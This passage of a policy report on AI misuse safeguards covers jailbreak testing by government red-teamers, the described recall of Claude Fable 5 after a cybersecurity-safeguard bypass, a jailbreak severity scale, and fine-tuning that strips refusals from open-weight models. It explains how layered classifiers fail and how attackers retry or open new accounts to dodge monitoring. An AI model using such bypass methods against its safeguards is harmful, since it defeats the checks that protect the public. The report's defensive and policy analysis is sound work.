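Anthropic gives some organisations much closer help. Its scientists have worked on drug development with six partners, including the drug company Bristol Myers Squibb and smaller biotechnology firms such as Enveda and BigHat Biosciences. Anthropic's *Early progress on accelerating drug development with Claude* (2026) adds that the company has started its own drug discovery programmes, some for rare childhood forms of muscular dystrophy. Patients may benefit whoever finds the drug, but Anthropic now decides which drug researchers can use its best models while doing the same kind of research itself, so rejected applicants have reason to question its decisions.

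Access also depends on nationality and location. ERP Today's *life sciences AI* reports that Mythos 5 stayed limited to approved US organisations after the US government lifted its restrictions on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in the summer. Anthropic also blocks users in some parts of the world from using Claude at all. TechSpot's *Anthropic says it blocked state-sponsored attempts to use Claude for bioweapons research* (2026) reports at least five cases in which suspected rogue actors got around those controls. An honest biologist in the same country is less likely to try and has fewer resources to do it.

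Supporters of vetting can point out that the most dangerous biology already takes place in approved laboratories. Someone legally allowed to grow a deadly virus has already passed much stricter checks than an AI developer's application form, so verification adds little to their burden. This argument is weaker for protein design, which a student can do on a laptop. Nor does it apply to people whose questions only resemble dangerous ones, such as a teacher preparing a lesson on toxins.

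Users also lose some privacy through verification. A drug company that describes its plans in an application could reveal an unpublished project. The 30-day retention rule also took some privacy from ordinary Fable users, although businesses that can store the records in their own cloud lose less.

Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* warns customers that safety monitoring could now become visible to government. The US government's part in Anthropic's verification programmes might reassure an American hospital, but a researcher abroad who investigates hacking by governments, including the American one, could reasonably decide to stay unverified and accept the blocks.

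## How well safeguards withstand people trying to get past them

Safeguards that block legitimate requests are justified only if they also stop people who mean harm, some of whom will work hard to get past them.

### What it means for a safeguard to work

No leading developer has met the strictest possible standard, which is that no attack ever succeeds. Anthropic acknowledged in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that probably no company can currently make a model perfectly resistant to jailbreaks, and that someone is likely to find a universal jailbreak eventually. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, attributes the problem to how these systems learn. Training gives a model or classifier only an approximate boundary between requests to allow and requests to refuse, so there will always be mistakes for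 an attacker to find.

Developers therefore settle for trying to make attacks difficult, so that few people succeed, and narrow, so that a success gives access to very little. They also try to detect attacks quickly so that they can close the attacker's account and fix the gap. Anthropic described its defences for Fable 5 in these terms, and gave this as its reason for keeping customers' data for 30 days.

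Whether that is good enough depends on who the attackers are. Suppose 100 people want a model's help with a cyberattack. Ninety give up after a refusal, eight try a jailbreak they found online, and two would spend weeks inventing one. A safeguard that defeats everyone except those two stops 98% of the people but may prevent much less than 98% of the harm, because people that persistent may well be better hackers too. In the formula for deciding when to block a request, k is the share of harm prevented, not the share of people stopped.

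The hours an attack takes can also mislead, because a universal jailbreak only has to be found once and can then be shared. If a skilled person finds one in seven hours and it works for six months, seven hours is very little for a criminal gang. If the developer fixes the gap the next day, the gang must start again to get another day's use.

### What testers have found

The most useful public evidence from outside the companies comes from the UK AI Security Institute, whose staff pose as attackers. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, says they found a universal jailbreak for every system they tested. Under these attacks, the systems gave forbidden information about as accurately as a similar model without safeguards would have.

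Some systems had still become much harder to break. AISI compared two leading models released six months apart, using requests related to biological misuse. On the first, an expert needed ten minutes to find and apply a weakness that was already public. The second took more than seven hours, about 40 times as long, and required a new attack. AISI expects a novice to need far longer. But the comparison covers only two systems and doesn't show whether the models' answers were correct or whether a novice could have used them.

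Safeguards improved most against biological misuse, where developers had concentrated their work. Davies (2025), in *State of Jailbreaks*, reports that AISI's testers took about five hours to get past these safeguards, compared with ten minutes for other harmful content. A headline about robust safeguards may therefore apply to little besides bioweapons.

More capable models don't automatically have better safeguards. Using data from a public competition, the UK AI Security Institute found that a model's score on a standard science test explained only about 10% of the variation in how well it resisted attacks. The institute thinks the effort a developer puts into its defences matters most. That is fairly encouraging, because a company with weak safeguards could probably improve them by putting more effort into them.

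Results since then have been mixed. According to CNAS, testers found no universal jailbreak in over 1,700 hours and 198,000 attempts against defences that Anthropic described in January 2026, although they found narrower ones. In April, AISI found a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 within six hours. CNAS thinks a stronger attack method that AISI developed in February made jailbreaks easier to find.

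The evidence on Fable 5 is mixed too. Anthropic reported that a bug bounty, which rewards outsiders for finding weaknesses, produced no universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours. Another outside tester sent Fable single harmful requests about cyberattacks, both plainly worded and combined with 30 published jailbreaks, and Fable complied with none. But AISI made progress towards a universal jailbreak in a brief test before launch. CNAS, citing Fable's system card, says AISI developed a jailbreak for single exchanges within hours and extended it to longer agent tasks within days.

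At the end of June, Anthropic still maintained that nobody had discovered a universal jailbreak for Fable 5. The disagreement may be partly about what "universal" means. AISI calls an attack universal if it works across a range of malicious requests. Anthropic used a stricter definition in its launch announcement, requiring that the attack let the user interact with the model as if it had no safeguards. An attack could meet only AISI's definition and still be dangerous. The hours of testing aren't directly comparable either, since a thousand hours of work by people of ordinary skill may test a safeguard less severely than one day of work by AISI's specialists.

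### How much several layers help

Because any single safeguard can fail, developers use several at once, an approach called defence in depth. Suppose a model has refusal training, a classifier that screens requests and another that screens replies, and each misses 10% of harmful requests. If their failures are independent, the share that gets past all three is

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001

or 0.1%. Out of 10,000 harmful requests, ten would succeed.

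Independence is a generous assumption. A request that fools one layer is more likely than average to fool the next, especially if the developer trained both on similar examples. Suppose whatever passes the first layer has an even chance of passing each later one. The share is then

0.1 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.025

or 2.5%, and 250 of the 10,000 requests would succeed. Each layer could still miss exactly 10% when tested alone, but together they would let through 25 times as many requests as the first calculation suggests. A developer that tested its layers separately and multiplied the results could be badly overconfident.

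Layers of safeguards help most when they rely on different information. Two classifiers that read the same text may well miss the same things. An identity check, a search through an account's history and a supplier's screening of DNA orders all examine something other than that text. Some systems also look more layered than they are. In Anthropic's two-stage classifier system, for example, the second stage can't catch what the first-stage probe misses.

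Attackers can also keep trying. If every attempt had an independent 2.5% chance of success, an attacker who made 100 attempts would have a 92% chance of succeeding at least once. Monitoring can lower those odds. If each failed attempt also had a 10% chance of getting the account closed, the attacker would have only about a 20% chance of succeeding before losing the account. They could open another account, but that takes effort, and an identity check would make it harder.

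This reasoning supports Anthropic's goal of making the remaining jailbreaks so slow and laborious that the company can catch them before anyone uses them at scale. The approach works best against attacks that need many requests, and is much less reassuring when someone could do most of the damage with a few answers.

### The recall of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 on Tuesday 9 June 2026. On Thursday evening, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), Amazon gave US officials a report by its researchers, who had found a way past the model's cybersecurity safeguards. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic. At least five other companies also called officials that evening or the next morning.

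An Anthropic source told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. on Friday, cited a national security threat without giving details, and gave the company 90 minutes to take down Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic left them up. Shortly after 5 p.m., the government used export control powers to issue its order on foreign nationals, and by about 10 p.m. Anthropic had cut off all users worldwide.

Both sides agree that the researchers got past a safeguard, but they disagree about how much the researchers gained. Anthropic says they gained very little. Fable had identified several software flaws and written code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7 could identify the same flaws, and that every model it tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration.

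Independent specialists mostly took Anthropic's side. Katie Moussouris, chief executive of Luta Security, read Amazon's report after Anthropic shared it with her. She told Axios that the researchers had asked questions any normal defender would ask, and that the government's response seemed well out of line with the findings. Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* reports that more than 80 security executives and experts signed a letter supporting the company.

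The government says that the bypass was serious and that Anthropic brushed it off. In Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls*, administration officials say the bypass unlocked Mythos's full hacking abilities. Sources also told Fox Business that the government had warned Anthropic that this release would be the first test of a new executive order on AI. In *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026), White House adviser David Sacks says the administration asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and acted reluctantly after he refused. A source close to Anthropic denies that the company ever refused to fix anything.

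Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick gave a broader reason in the letter imposing the controls. He cited the risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models. Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary responsible for export controls, later told a congressional committee that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" (S&P Global, 2026) but on the government's evaluation of the risks of spreading the model.

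In Axios' *Scoop* (2026), one official gives a reason that has less to do with the quality of the safeguards. The official says the models had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own security, which might take a few weeks. This reason could justify a delay even if the jailbreak was minor, provided the government used the time well.

Anthropic has better evidence than the government about what the researchers obtained. It named the rival models that could do the same, so other people could check. The government had given no official public explanation a week later, according to a news report posted by Rep. Liccardo's office. Fortune (2026) reports that officials heard Anthropic's argument about other models on the day but still maintained that the bypass unlocked dangerous abilities.

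If weaker models can find a flaw, that shows only that the flaw was easy to find, not what else the same bypass could have obtained. To show that the bypass was harmless, someone would have to use it to search for flaws that only Mythos can find, and fail. The reassurances come from Anthropic itself. It says that the technique exposed no abilities unique to Mythos, and that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, tested the safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong.

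In response, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. The company says any answers that still get through lack the detail an attacker would need. The classifier also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging.

The government let a group of US organisations back onto Mythos 5 on 26 June and lifted the controls on both Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on 30 June. Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to look for and fix security risks, report malicious activity, and cooperate on protocols for its current and future models, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026). He warned that the department could reimpose the controls if the company broke these commitments or circumstances changed.

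### A scale for judging jailbreaks

In June, Anthropic and the government had no agreed way to describe how serious a jailbreak was. Anthropic has since published an early draft of a Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, which it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. Four criteria determine a jailbreak's level, from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below.

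| Criterion | Scores low when | Scores high when |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Existing tools or weaker models can do the same | The output greatly speeds up the work of experts |
| Breadth | The jailbreak works on only one software flaw | It works on many targets and kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponisation | The user needs skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
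| Discoverability | Finding it takes months of specialist work | It is already public |

If the capability gain is zero, the jailbreak gets level 0, however broad or easy it is. Otherwise the four scores add up to a minimum level. Assessors can raise this level, for example if the developer has no quick fix, but can't lower it.

Capability gain depends on what other tools could do at the time. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a severe flaw, made public in December 2021, in widely used software. A jailbreak would have been serious if it had let a model find Log4Shell when no other tool could. The same jailbreak would score 0 today because every security scanner detects the flaw.

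The jailbreak in the Amazon report belongs at level 0 if Anthropic is right that it gave attackers nothing they couldn't get from weaker models. It would score high on both capability gain and breadth if officials are right that it gave access to Mythos's full abilities. The scale can't determine which account is true, but it shows that somebody needs to try the bypass on harder targets.

Stopping an assessment when the capability gain is zero is risky for the same reason. A hasty assessor could dismiss a broad, easy and public jailbreak because the first few things anyone tried were unremarkable. Assessors could also become complacent because the baseline moves: as other companies' models improve, the same dangerous behaviour will score lower, even if hospitals and power companies are no better protected against it.

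CNAS proposes similar criteria but also asks whether a jailbreak works only in a single exchange or also in long agent tasks, which matters more as people use agents to carry out whole attacks. The bigger difference is that CNAS wants CAISI and the National Security Agency to do the scoring. They would reproduce each reported attack, test variants of it, and try it on other companies' models. The government would then choose a proportionate response, ranging from having the developer patch the gap to cutting off public access. A quick assessment of this kind, published as far as security allowed, might have prevented much of the argument in June.

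### Repairable or too fragile

The recall can be taken as good news about model-level controls. Researchers found a gap, and within three weeks Anthropic closed it for every user at once, which it could do only because it had kept the weights. There is little evidence that anyone used the bypass to do harm. Nolan relays a Semafor report that the government suspected a Chinese-linked group of using it, but the basis for the suspicion was unclear, and Anthropic said the White House had never raised Chinese access with the company.

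False alarms rose after the repair but fell with Fable 5.1, even though Anthropic had widened the safety margin because the new model was better at hacking. The company had found no evidence of a critical jailbreak for that version, which doesn't rule out less severe ones.

But the 99% figure applies to one technique, and an attacker blocked by the new classifier will try something else. Repairs also depend on somebody reporting the problem, as Amazon's researchers did and a criminal would not have. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* finds that most AI companies exclude jailbreaks from their programmes for outsiders to report flaws. Anthropic's new programme for Fable 5 is more open than most, since anyone can submit a finding without signing a confidentiality agreement, but it pays nothing and covers only cybersecurity.

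Albergotti (2026), in *US limits use of Anthropic AI models Fable 5 and Mythos*, argues that every AI model has been jailbroken, so if Mythos is as dangerous as Anthropic says, Fable may be too. He also allows that Anthropic may be wrong about how dangerous Mythos is.

This argument treats all jailbreaks as alike. A narrow jailbreak that reaches only the safety margin doesn't turn Fable into Mythos, but a universal one would come close, and Anthropic expects that someone will find one. A lot then depends on how much harm people could do before the company noticed.

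The harm from cyberattacks might be manageable, because an attack usually takes many requests, giving monitoring more chances to detect it, and victims can often repair the damage. Safeguards can also be useful even if they only work for a while. The UK AI Security Institute points out that any given capability gets cheaper to develop over time, so safeguards on the best models can only delay its misuse. It calls this delay an "adaptation buffer", during which defenders can prepare.

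Delaying the misuse of a pathogen helps less if nobody uses the time to develop a vaccine or improve the screening of DNA orders. A developer also can't rely on fixing a gap in the safeguards after the first serious misuse. Safeguards that specialists can break in hours are still worth having here because they stop people with less skill, but they are a poor reason to relax the other barriers.

Demanding perfect safeguards would also cause problems. Anthropic argued that if the government recalled models over every narrow jailbreak, no leading developer could release a new model. Security experts quoted in Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) worry that developers who fear punishment will remove abilities that defenders already use. Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, quoted by Nolan, warned that the order could discourage companies from being open with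 the government about their models. If so, officials would hear about fewer jailbreaks, including serious ones.

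## Whether controls still matter when model weights are public

Anthropic could repair Fable 5's safeguards for every user at once, but Moonshot AI can't do that for Kimi K3, because other people now have the weights and can change them.

### What a download leaves behind

A developer can publish a safety classifier together with a model's weights, and honest firms may be glad to have it. But the classifier is separate software, and *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) points out that anyone who has the model can switch it off. The developer also can no longer withdraw the model. In April 2025, OpenAI went back to the previous version of GPT-4o after outsiders found that an update flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. It cannot do the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model it released that August, which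 people have been downloading more than 3 million times a month.

Refusal training comes with the published weights, but further training can remove it. Casper and colleagues report that people have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models to disable their safeguards, and that altered open image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic sexual images of children. A company can also weaken a model's refusals by accident when training it on harmless company documents.

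Limiting what the model knows is therefore the control most likely to last. If a model never learned a dangerous subject, an attacker has to teach the model that subject, which takes suitable text as well as computing power.

### Filtering that survives retraining

The best public evidence that filtering training data can work comes from *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025). The team trained several language models from scratch that differed only in their training data. One was trained on all the data. For the others, software flagged every document containing two or more terms drawn from a collection of papers related to biological threats. In the strictest version, the team deleted every flagged document, about 8% of those in the main training run. In a milder version, a small classifier rechecked the flagged documents in the last phase of training, and those it classified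 as harmless were restored. The filtering used less than 1% as much computing as the training.

The team then tested the models on subjects such as virology, using harmless questions as a proxy for knowledge of biological weapons. The filtered models did much worse than the unfiltered one, and in one format they did no better than chance. The team found no loss of ability on unrelated subjects.

To imitate an attacker, O'Brien and colleagues further trained each model on text about the missing subjects. The filtered models resisted 10,000 steps (rounds of adjustments to the weights) of this training, covering about 300 million tokens. Safeguards that developers add to a finished model had usually failed within a few hundred steps. Retraining on ordinary encyclopaedia articles didn't restore the knowledge either, but it quickly undid circuit breaking, a rival method that trains a finished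 model to scramble its processing of a dangerous subject.

The attack's ten thousand steps took only about 17 hours on two high-end chips, and the team acknowledges that somebody able to run 100 steps could almost certainly run thousands. It thinks suitable text would be harder to obtain. The harmless collection used in the study, together with related datasets and test questions, cost more than $200,000 to make, and a collection of real weapons instructions would need rarer expertise. Filtering may therefore stop a novice and delay a small group, but it would do much less against a state weapons programme that already employs experts.

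The filtered models also answered questions well when the researchers put the abstract of a relevant paper in the prompt. Adding circuit breaking helped, but no combination of defences withstood an attacker who could also retrain the model. O'Brien and colleagues observe that a person who can find the right paper with a search engine gains little from having a model search for it, but this is less reassuring if the person couldn't have understood the paper alone.

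Filtering suits some dangers better than others. Other researchers who filtered out toxic text got models that were sometimes easier to attack, perhaps because a model needs no special knowledge to produce abusive text. Casper and colleagues say it is still unclear whether filtering can separate offensive hacking from defensive security. Training on deliberately false information, which the Frontier Model Forum had listed as an experimental idea, also did badly in the *Deep Ignorance* experiments, where it often raised the filtered models' scores.

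All these models were small, and weaker than other open models of their size. The study can't show whether a much larger model would infer the missing material from what the filters left in.

### OpenAI's tests before it released gpt-oss

OpenAI had less success with filtering in gpt-oss. It reused its existing filters for weapons-related text and roughly halved several biology datasets. But in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) found that the finished model did about as well on biology as o4-mini, a similar OpenAI model trained without that cut. O'Brien's team filtered its data far more thoroughly, which may explain the different result.

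In the more useful part of its work, OpenAI tried to find out what an attacker could turn the model into. It assumed an attacker with technical skill, good data and millions of dollars' worth of computing, but without the means to train such a model from scratch. Its researchers then took the attacker's role, using OpenAI's best training methods. They first trained the model to refuse almost no unsafe requests, without making it less capable, and then trained it to be as good as possible at biology and hacking.

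The altered gpt-oss did slightly better than OpenAI's closed model o3 on one of the company's biology tests and worse on the others. In outside tests by the nonprofit SecureBio, it did about as well as o3 on average, and three to five points better than DeepSeek's open R1 model equipped with a web browser. Wallace and colleagues hadn't given the rival open models the same extra training, so this comparison probably overstates how much gpt-oss added. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that gpt-oss had not reached the "High" level of risk, which in biology means that a model could give a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat.

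Casper and colleagues know of no other leading open model whose developer reported tests like these before release. But the conclusion depended heavily on the date. OpenAI was already treating its closed product ChatGPT Agent as High in biology. If open models keep matching closed ones some months later, a developer that repeats the test honestly will eventually get a result that counts against publishing. Comparing each new model with existing open ones won't prevent this, because the existing ones keep getting more capable too.

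Better tamper resistance could change that, but progress has been slow. Inventors of new training methods often report that their methods withstand thousands or tens of thousands of examples of hostile training. Casper and colleagues find that when other researchers test the same kinds of method, the best last for only several hundred steps, and the longer-lasting ones tend to damage the model's general knowledge. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, considers recent work by Anthropic and AE Studio on "modular training strategies" promising, but he has given no figures for it.

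### The July 2026 letter

Moonshot launched Kimi K3 as a service on 16 July 2026 and promised to publish the weights by 27 July. The company said the model rivalled the best from OpenAI and Anthropic. The launch rattled investors and led policymakers in Washington to talk of a crackdown on Chinese AI, according to *Nvidia, Microsoft lead call for open-weight AI models after Kimi* (Shepard, 2026).

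On 24 July, a group of technology companies led by Nvidia and Microsoft published an open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). Fortune reports that it had 25 signatories at first. By 3 August, Microsoft counted more than 270, including Amazon, Meta, Palantir, Hugging Face and the Linux Foundation. Google and OpenAI signed over the first weekend, but Anthropic did not.

The signatories' case is partly economic. A start-up or university can build on an open model without paying for training, and can use a small, cheap model when it doesn't need the best one. Open models create competition among developers and among the firms that sell chips, cloud services and applications. Customers keep control of their data and can't easily get locked into one supplier.

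The signatories also defend open weights on safety grounds. They admit that developers can't control weights once they are released, and that altered versions are hard to trace or reverse. But they argue that defenders need models as capable as the ones attackers use, and that many researchers can find and fix weaknesses in a model they can inspect. They add that closed models can also be breached or misused, or fail in ways outsiders can't detect, and that if everyone relies on a few closed models, each becomes a single point of failure.

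The strongest of these arguments is about relying on a few suppliers. The June recall left every Fable 5 customer without the model for more than two weeks. A hospital running a downloaded model would not have lost access to it.

The argument that weights should be public so people can inspect them is weaker than the comparison with open-source software suggests. A programmer can read the faulty line in a program and correct it, but nobody can read a model's weights that way. A correction also doesn't reach copies that people have already altered. But some safety research needs the weights. O'Brien's team had to retrain the models to measure how well filtering lasts. A developer could give selected researchers that access without publishing the weights, but it would then choose who inspects its work.

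Amodei replied on 27 July in a post that Anthropic published. He wrote that the company had never advocated a ban on open-weight models, and called those without dangerous capabilities a public good. He argued that banning American businesses from using Chinese models would do nothing about misuse, because the people he worries about are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. He agreed with the letter on access, customers' control and, for some uses, competition.

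He disagreed that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop, or that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He thought the opposite at least as likely, especially in biology, where defence can take years. He asked for tighter limits on selling chips to China and for action against large-scale distillation. He also wanted mandatory pre-release safety tests for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed. The danger of an open model would then be judged by its test results.

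The two sides are closer than the publicity implied. The signatories ask policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions" and to base protections on demonstrated harms, and a test could demonstrate such a harm. They disagree mainly about who has the burden of proof. Amodei would require the developer of a powerful model to pass a test before publishing the weights, while the signatories would mostly let the developer publish unless someone shows a harm.

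### Who stands to gain

Nvidia sells more chips when more people run models, regardless of who made them. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* describes an industry dividing by commercial interest, with infrastructure companies in favour of open weights and developers that sell access to closed models more sceptical. Many smaller signatories host open models or build on them, so restricting open weights would directly hurt their business.

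Anthropic sells closed models, and White House adviser David Sacks was among those who accused it of using safety to defend its business, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban*. The measures Amodei proposed would help the company. Limits on chips would slow its Chinese rivals, and action against distillation would make its models harder to copy. But he opposed a ban on open-weight models, even though he acknowledged that it would have protected Anthropic more.

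Companies' positions don't always match their financial interests. OpenAI and Google both signed the letter even though they sell mostly closed models, but both also publish some open models, and signing commits them to very little. Neither side's interests show whether it is right about attackers and defenders.

### How many months closed models are ahead

If the weights of a comparable model will soon be public, controls on a closed model can only delay misuse of its abilities. The value of that delay depends on how long it lasts and how people use the time.

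The most recent estimate puts open-weight models six to seven months behind the frontier in cybersecurity. It comes from *Open-weight models*, a page by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, and is for October 2026, based on GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai. In July, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the lag at four to seven months. The two used different tests, so the figures don't show that the gap widened over the summer. *How far behind are open models?* compared 17 benchmarks and found that the lag also varies with the subject and the kind of test.

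| Estimate | What it compares | Lag of open models |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cybersecurity | 6–7 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Separate hacking tasks and simulated network attacks | 4–7 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability | 4 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Tests with published questions | 4–6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Tests with private questions | 8–10 months |

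The last two rows suggest that published tests overstate the ability of open models, perhaps because developers can train with those tests in mind. A lag on a test is also only a rough guide to when a dangerous ability becomes available. AISI warned that its figures couldn't predict whether open models would soon repeat the unusually large jump in hacking ability that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April.

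On the October estimate, an ability that first appears in a closed model in January will be available in a free, downloadable model about 28 weeks later, in July or August. Suppose defenders with early access take ten weeks to find the flaws in a hospital's software, the supplier takes eight to repair them, and the hospital takes 16 to install the repairs. That adds up to 34 weeks, so the hospital will be exposed for about six. If the defenders first spend two months waiting for verified access, it will be exposed for about 15.

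The period between a fix's release and its installation is particularly dangerous, because the published fix shows attackers where the flaw was. In a report of 29 October, Epoch AI describes how GLM-5.3 turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the update, for six releases at about $1,000 each. Defenders may therefore gain more from installing updates faster than from finding more flaws. Early access to a closed model helps defenders find and fix flaws, but a small hospital's main problem may be that it has nobody to install the update.

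The lag also affects which requests a closed model should block, because a block prevents less harm once attackers can get the same help elsewhere. In the earlier cyberattack example, a block prevented a fifth of the harm, and the developer should block when more than about 1 in 2,000 of the people asking intends harm. If an equally good open model appears and a block then prevents only a hundredth of the harm, the threshold rises to about 1 in 100. A developer that never relaxed its blocks would keep burdening honest users while preventing less and less harm.

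Controls would still have some benefit, because not every attacker will move to an open model. Price is unlikely to keep attackers from switching. AISI found that a long simulated attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and just over $1 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. But the largest open models need expensive machines, so most people use them through a hosting company, which can screen requests and close accounts. That gives defenders a little more time, until models with similar abilities can run on a home computer. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that this takes a year or less.

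An attacker may also choose a weaker model because it has fewer safeguards. AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, tested Kimi K3 before Moonshot published the weights. CAISI (2026) reports that the model reached step 17 of a 32-step attack on a simulated company network on average, compared with step 28.5 for the best American models and step 11 for GLM-5.2. It finished the attack in one of ten attempts. The testers had turned off the American models' external safeguards, which an ordinary customer can't do. Kimi K3's own safeguards didn't stop it from attempting exploits or attacks. Kimi K3 could therefore be more useful than Fable to someone whom Fable's classifiers keep blocking.

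### What distillation does to the lag

Training on a stronger model's answers, known as distillation, takes much less computing than starting from nothing, so it lets followers catch up sooner. Amodei says it can bring Chinese developers, despite their shortage of chips, to within a few months of the American ones. Michael Kratsios, a White House science adviser, accused Moonshot of using Fable's best answers to train Kimi K3.

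Fable can't have been the only source of Kimi K3's ability. When Kimi K3 appeared, Anthropic had offered Fable for less than three weeks in total, before and after the June recall. That could be long enough to collect answers for a late stage of training, but not to account for a whole model.

The safeguards on a closed model might limit what another model can learn from its outputs. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* points out that Anthropic's classifiers block advanced hacking requests, so any dataset collected from Claude would contain few answers to them. This could explain why Kimi K3 comes close to the best models on general tests but scored 32% on a test of exploit writing, compared with 76% for the leading American models. If so, Anthropic's classifiers also help protect people from a model that Anthropic doesn't control.

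The idea is plausible but unproven. Moonshot might have put less work into hacking, and GLM-5.2 scored lower still. A developer can also teach a model the missing skill in other ways, such as practice on test networks. Blocking certain answers may lengthen the lag for the most dangerous abilities but can't make it permanent.

The signatories of the July letter defend distillation as a common and legitimate technique, and want targeted legal and commercial remedies for unlawful copying. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, found this the only surprising part of the letter. Amodei also accepts targeted remedies. A developer trying to stop distillation has to distinguish a rival's thousands of accounts from those of thousands of ordinary customers, which gives it another reason to monitor everyone.

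### Whether restricting access makes AI less safe

Some defenders of open models argue that restrictions would increase the danger. Their best example is Hugging Face, which turned to GLM-5.2 when closed models refused to help it investigate the July attack. In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, says that systems able to stop one attack can fend off millions more. Papadatos, a critic of releasing dangerous capabilities openly, replies that a hospital can't change its tactics in a week, as a ransomware gang can.

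The case shows that defenders sometimes need a model whose developer can't refuse them, but not that everyone does. Anthropic or OpenAI could have met that need by giving Hugging Face verified access in advance, although a company under attack by OpenAI's agents might reasonably not want to depend on OpenAI.

*The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) argues that open models are one of the few ways most of the world can run AI independently, because only 39 countries host public cloud regions and only 30 of those have the specialised chips that AI needs. If Western governments restrict these models without offering an alternative, Gomes expects people to turn to smuggled chips, unofficial tools and suppliers outside Western rules, where nobody can check what they do. American prosecutors broke up one network that had smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips. In a survey of cybersecurity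 leaders, 69% of organisations suspected or knew that staff were using prohibited AI tools.

This evidence shows that people evade restrictions, but not that the result is more dangerous than free access. The survey concerns employees using public AI services at work, which has little to do with building weapons. Smuggling makes chips slower and more expensive to get, so the restriction may still partly work. Gomes is more persuasive about dependence than about safety. A clinic in a country with no suitable data centres poses no threat to anyone, and it would lose a great deal if it could no longer download a model.

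Gomes would rather build the controls into chips, so the hardware could record or limit dangerous uses of any model. Older chips without those features would stay in use for years, and the records could be used for surveillance.

The harm a restriction does depends on what it restricts. A ban on American firms' use of Chinese models would take tools from defenders such as Hugging Face, while criminals kept their copies. A pre-release test or a short delay takes much less away from defenders. Z.ai itself postponed publishing GLM-5.3's weights while it completed safety work, as Abdullahi reports in *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*.

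Testing can also be quick. Just Security cites the Kimi K3 assessment as proof that governments can examine a new model together and publish the results within days. On 23 July, four days before Moonshot's deadline for publishing the weights, the British and American testers reported that the model's safeguards did not stop it from helping with exploits. TechInformed confirms that Moonshot has since published the weights. The test gave defenders a few days' warning, but neither government had the authority to make Moonshot, a Chinese company, delay publication.

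## Who should set the controls, and under what law

Neither Britain nor the United States could make Moonshot wait. Six weeks earlier, though, a letter from the US Commerce Department had led Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 worldwide. Commerce relied on export law because Congress has never passed a law on when an AI model is too dangerous to release. A legislature writing such a law would have to decide whom it covers, what it requires and who can overrule the developer.

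### Models, uses, companies or promises

A rule can cover every model above a technical threshold, usually the number of arithmetic operations used in training. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses "systemic risk". SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in September 2024, would have set the threshold at 10²⁶. A developer can count operations before releasing a model, so its duties begin before anyone is harmed. Such a rule also limits the paperwork to a few developers, without restricting how their customers use the models.

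But computing power is only a rough guide to danger. Around the time of the veto, OpenAI released o1-mini, a small model that could outperform many leading ones at programming. Ball and Ramakrishnan think it almost certainly fell below SB 1047's threshold. It can also be unclear which operations to count. Suppose a training run takes 0.8 × 10²⁶ operations, and generating artificial text for it takes another 0.3 × 10²⁶. The model exceeds a threshold of 10²⁶ only if the operations used to generate the text are included. In a statement on the Future of Life Institute's website, drafters of the EU's code of practice warned that the EU threshold could soon be out of date. They had written their chapter with about 5 to 15 companies in mind.

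A law could name the dangerous abilities themselves instead of using a proxy for them. Ball and Ramakrishnan object that this would give developers a reason not to look for those abilities.

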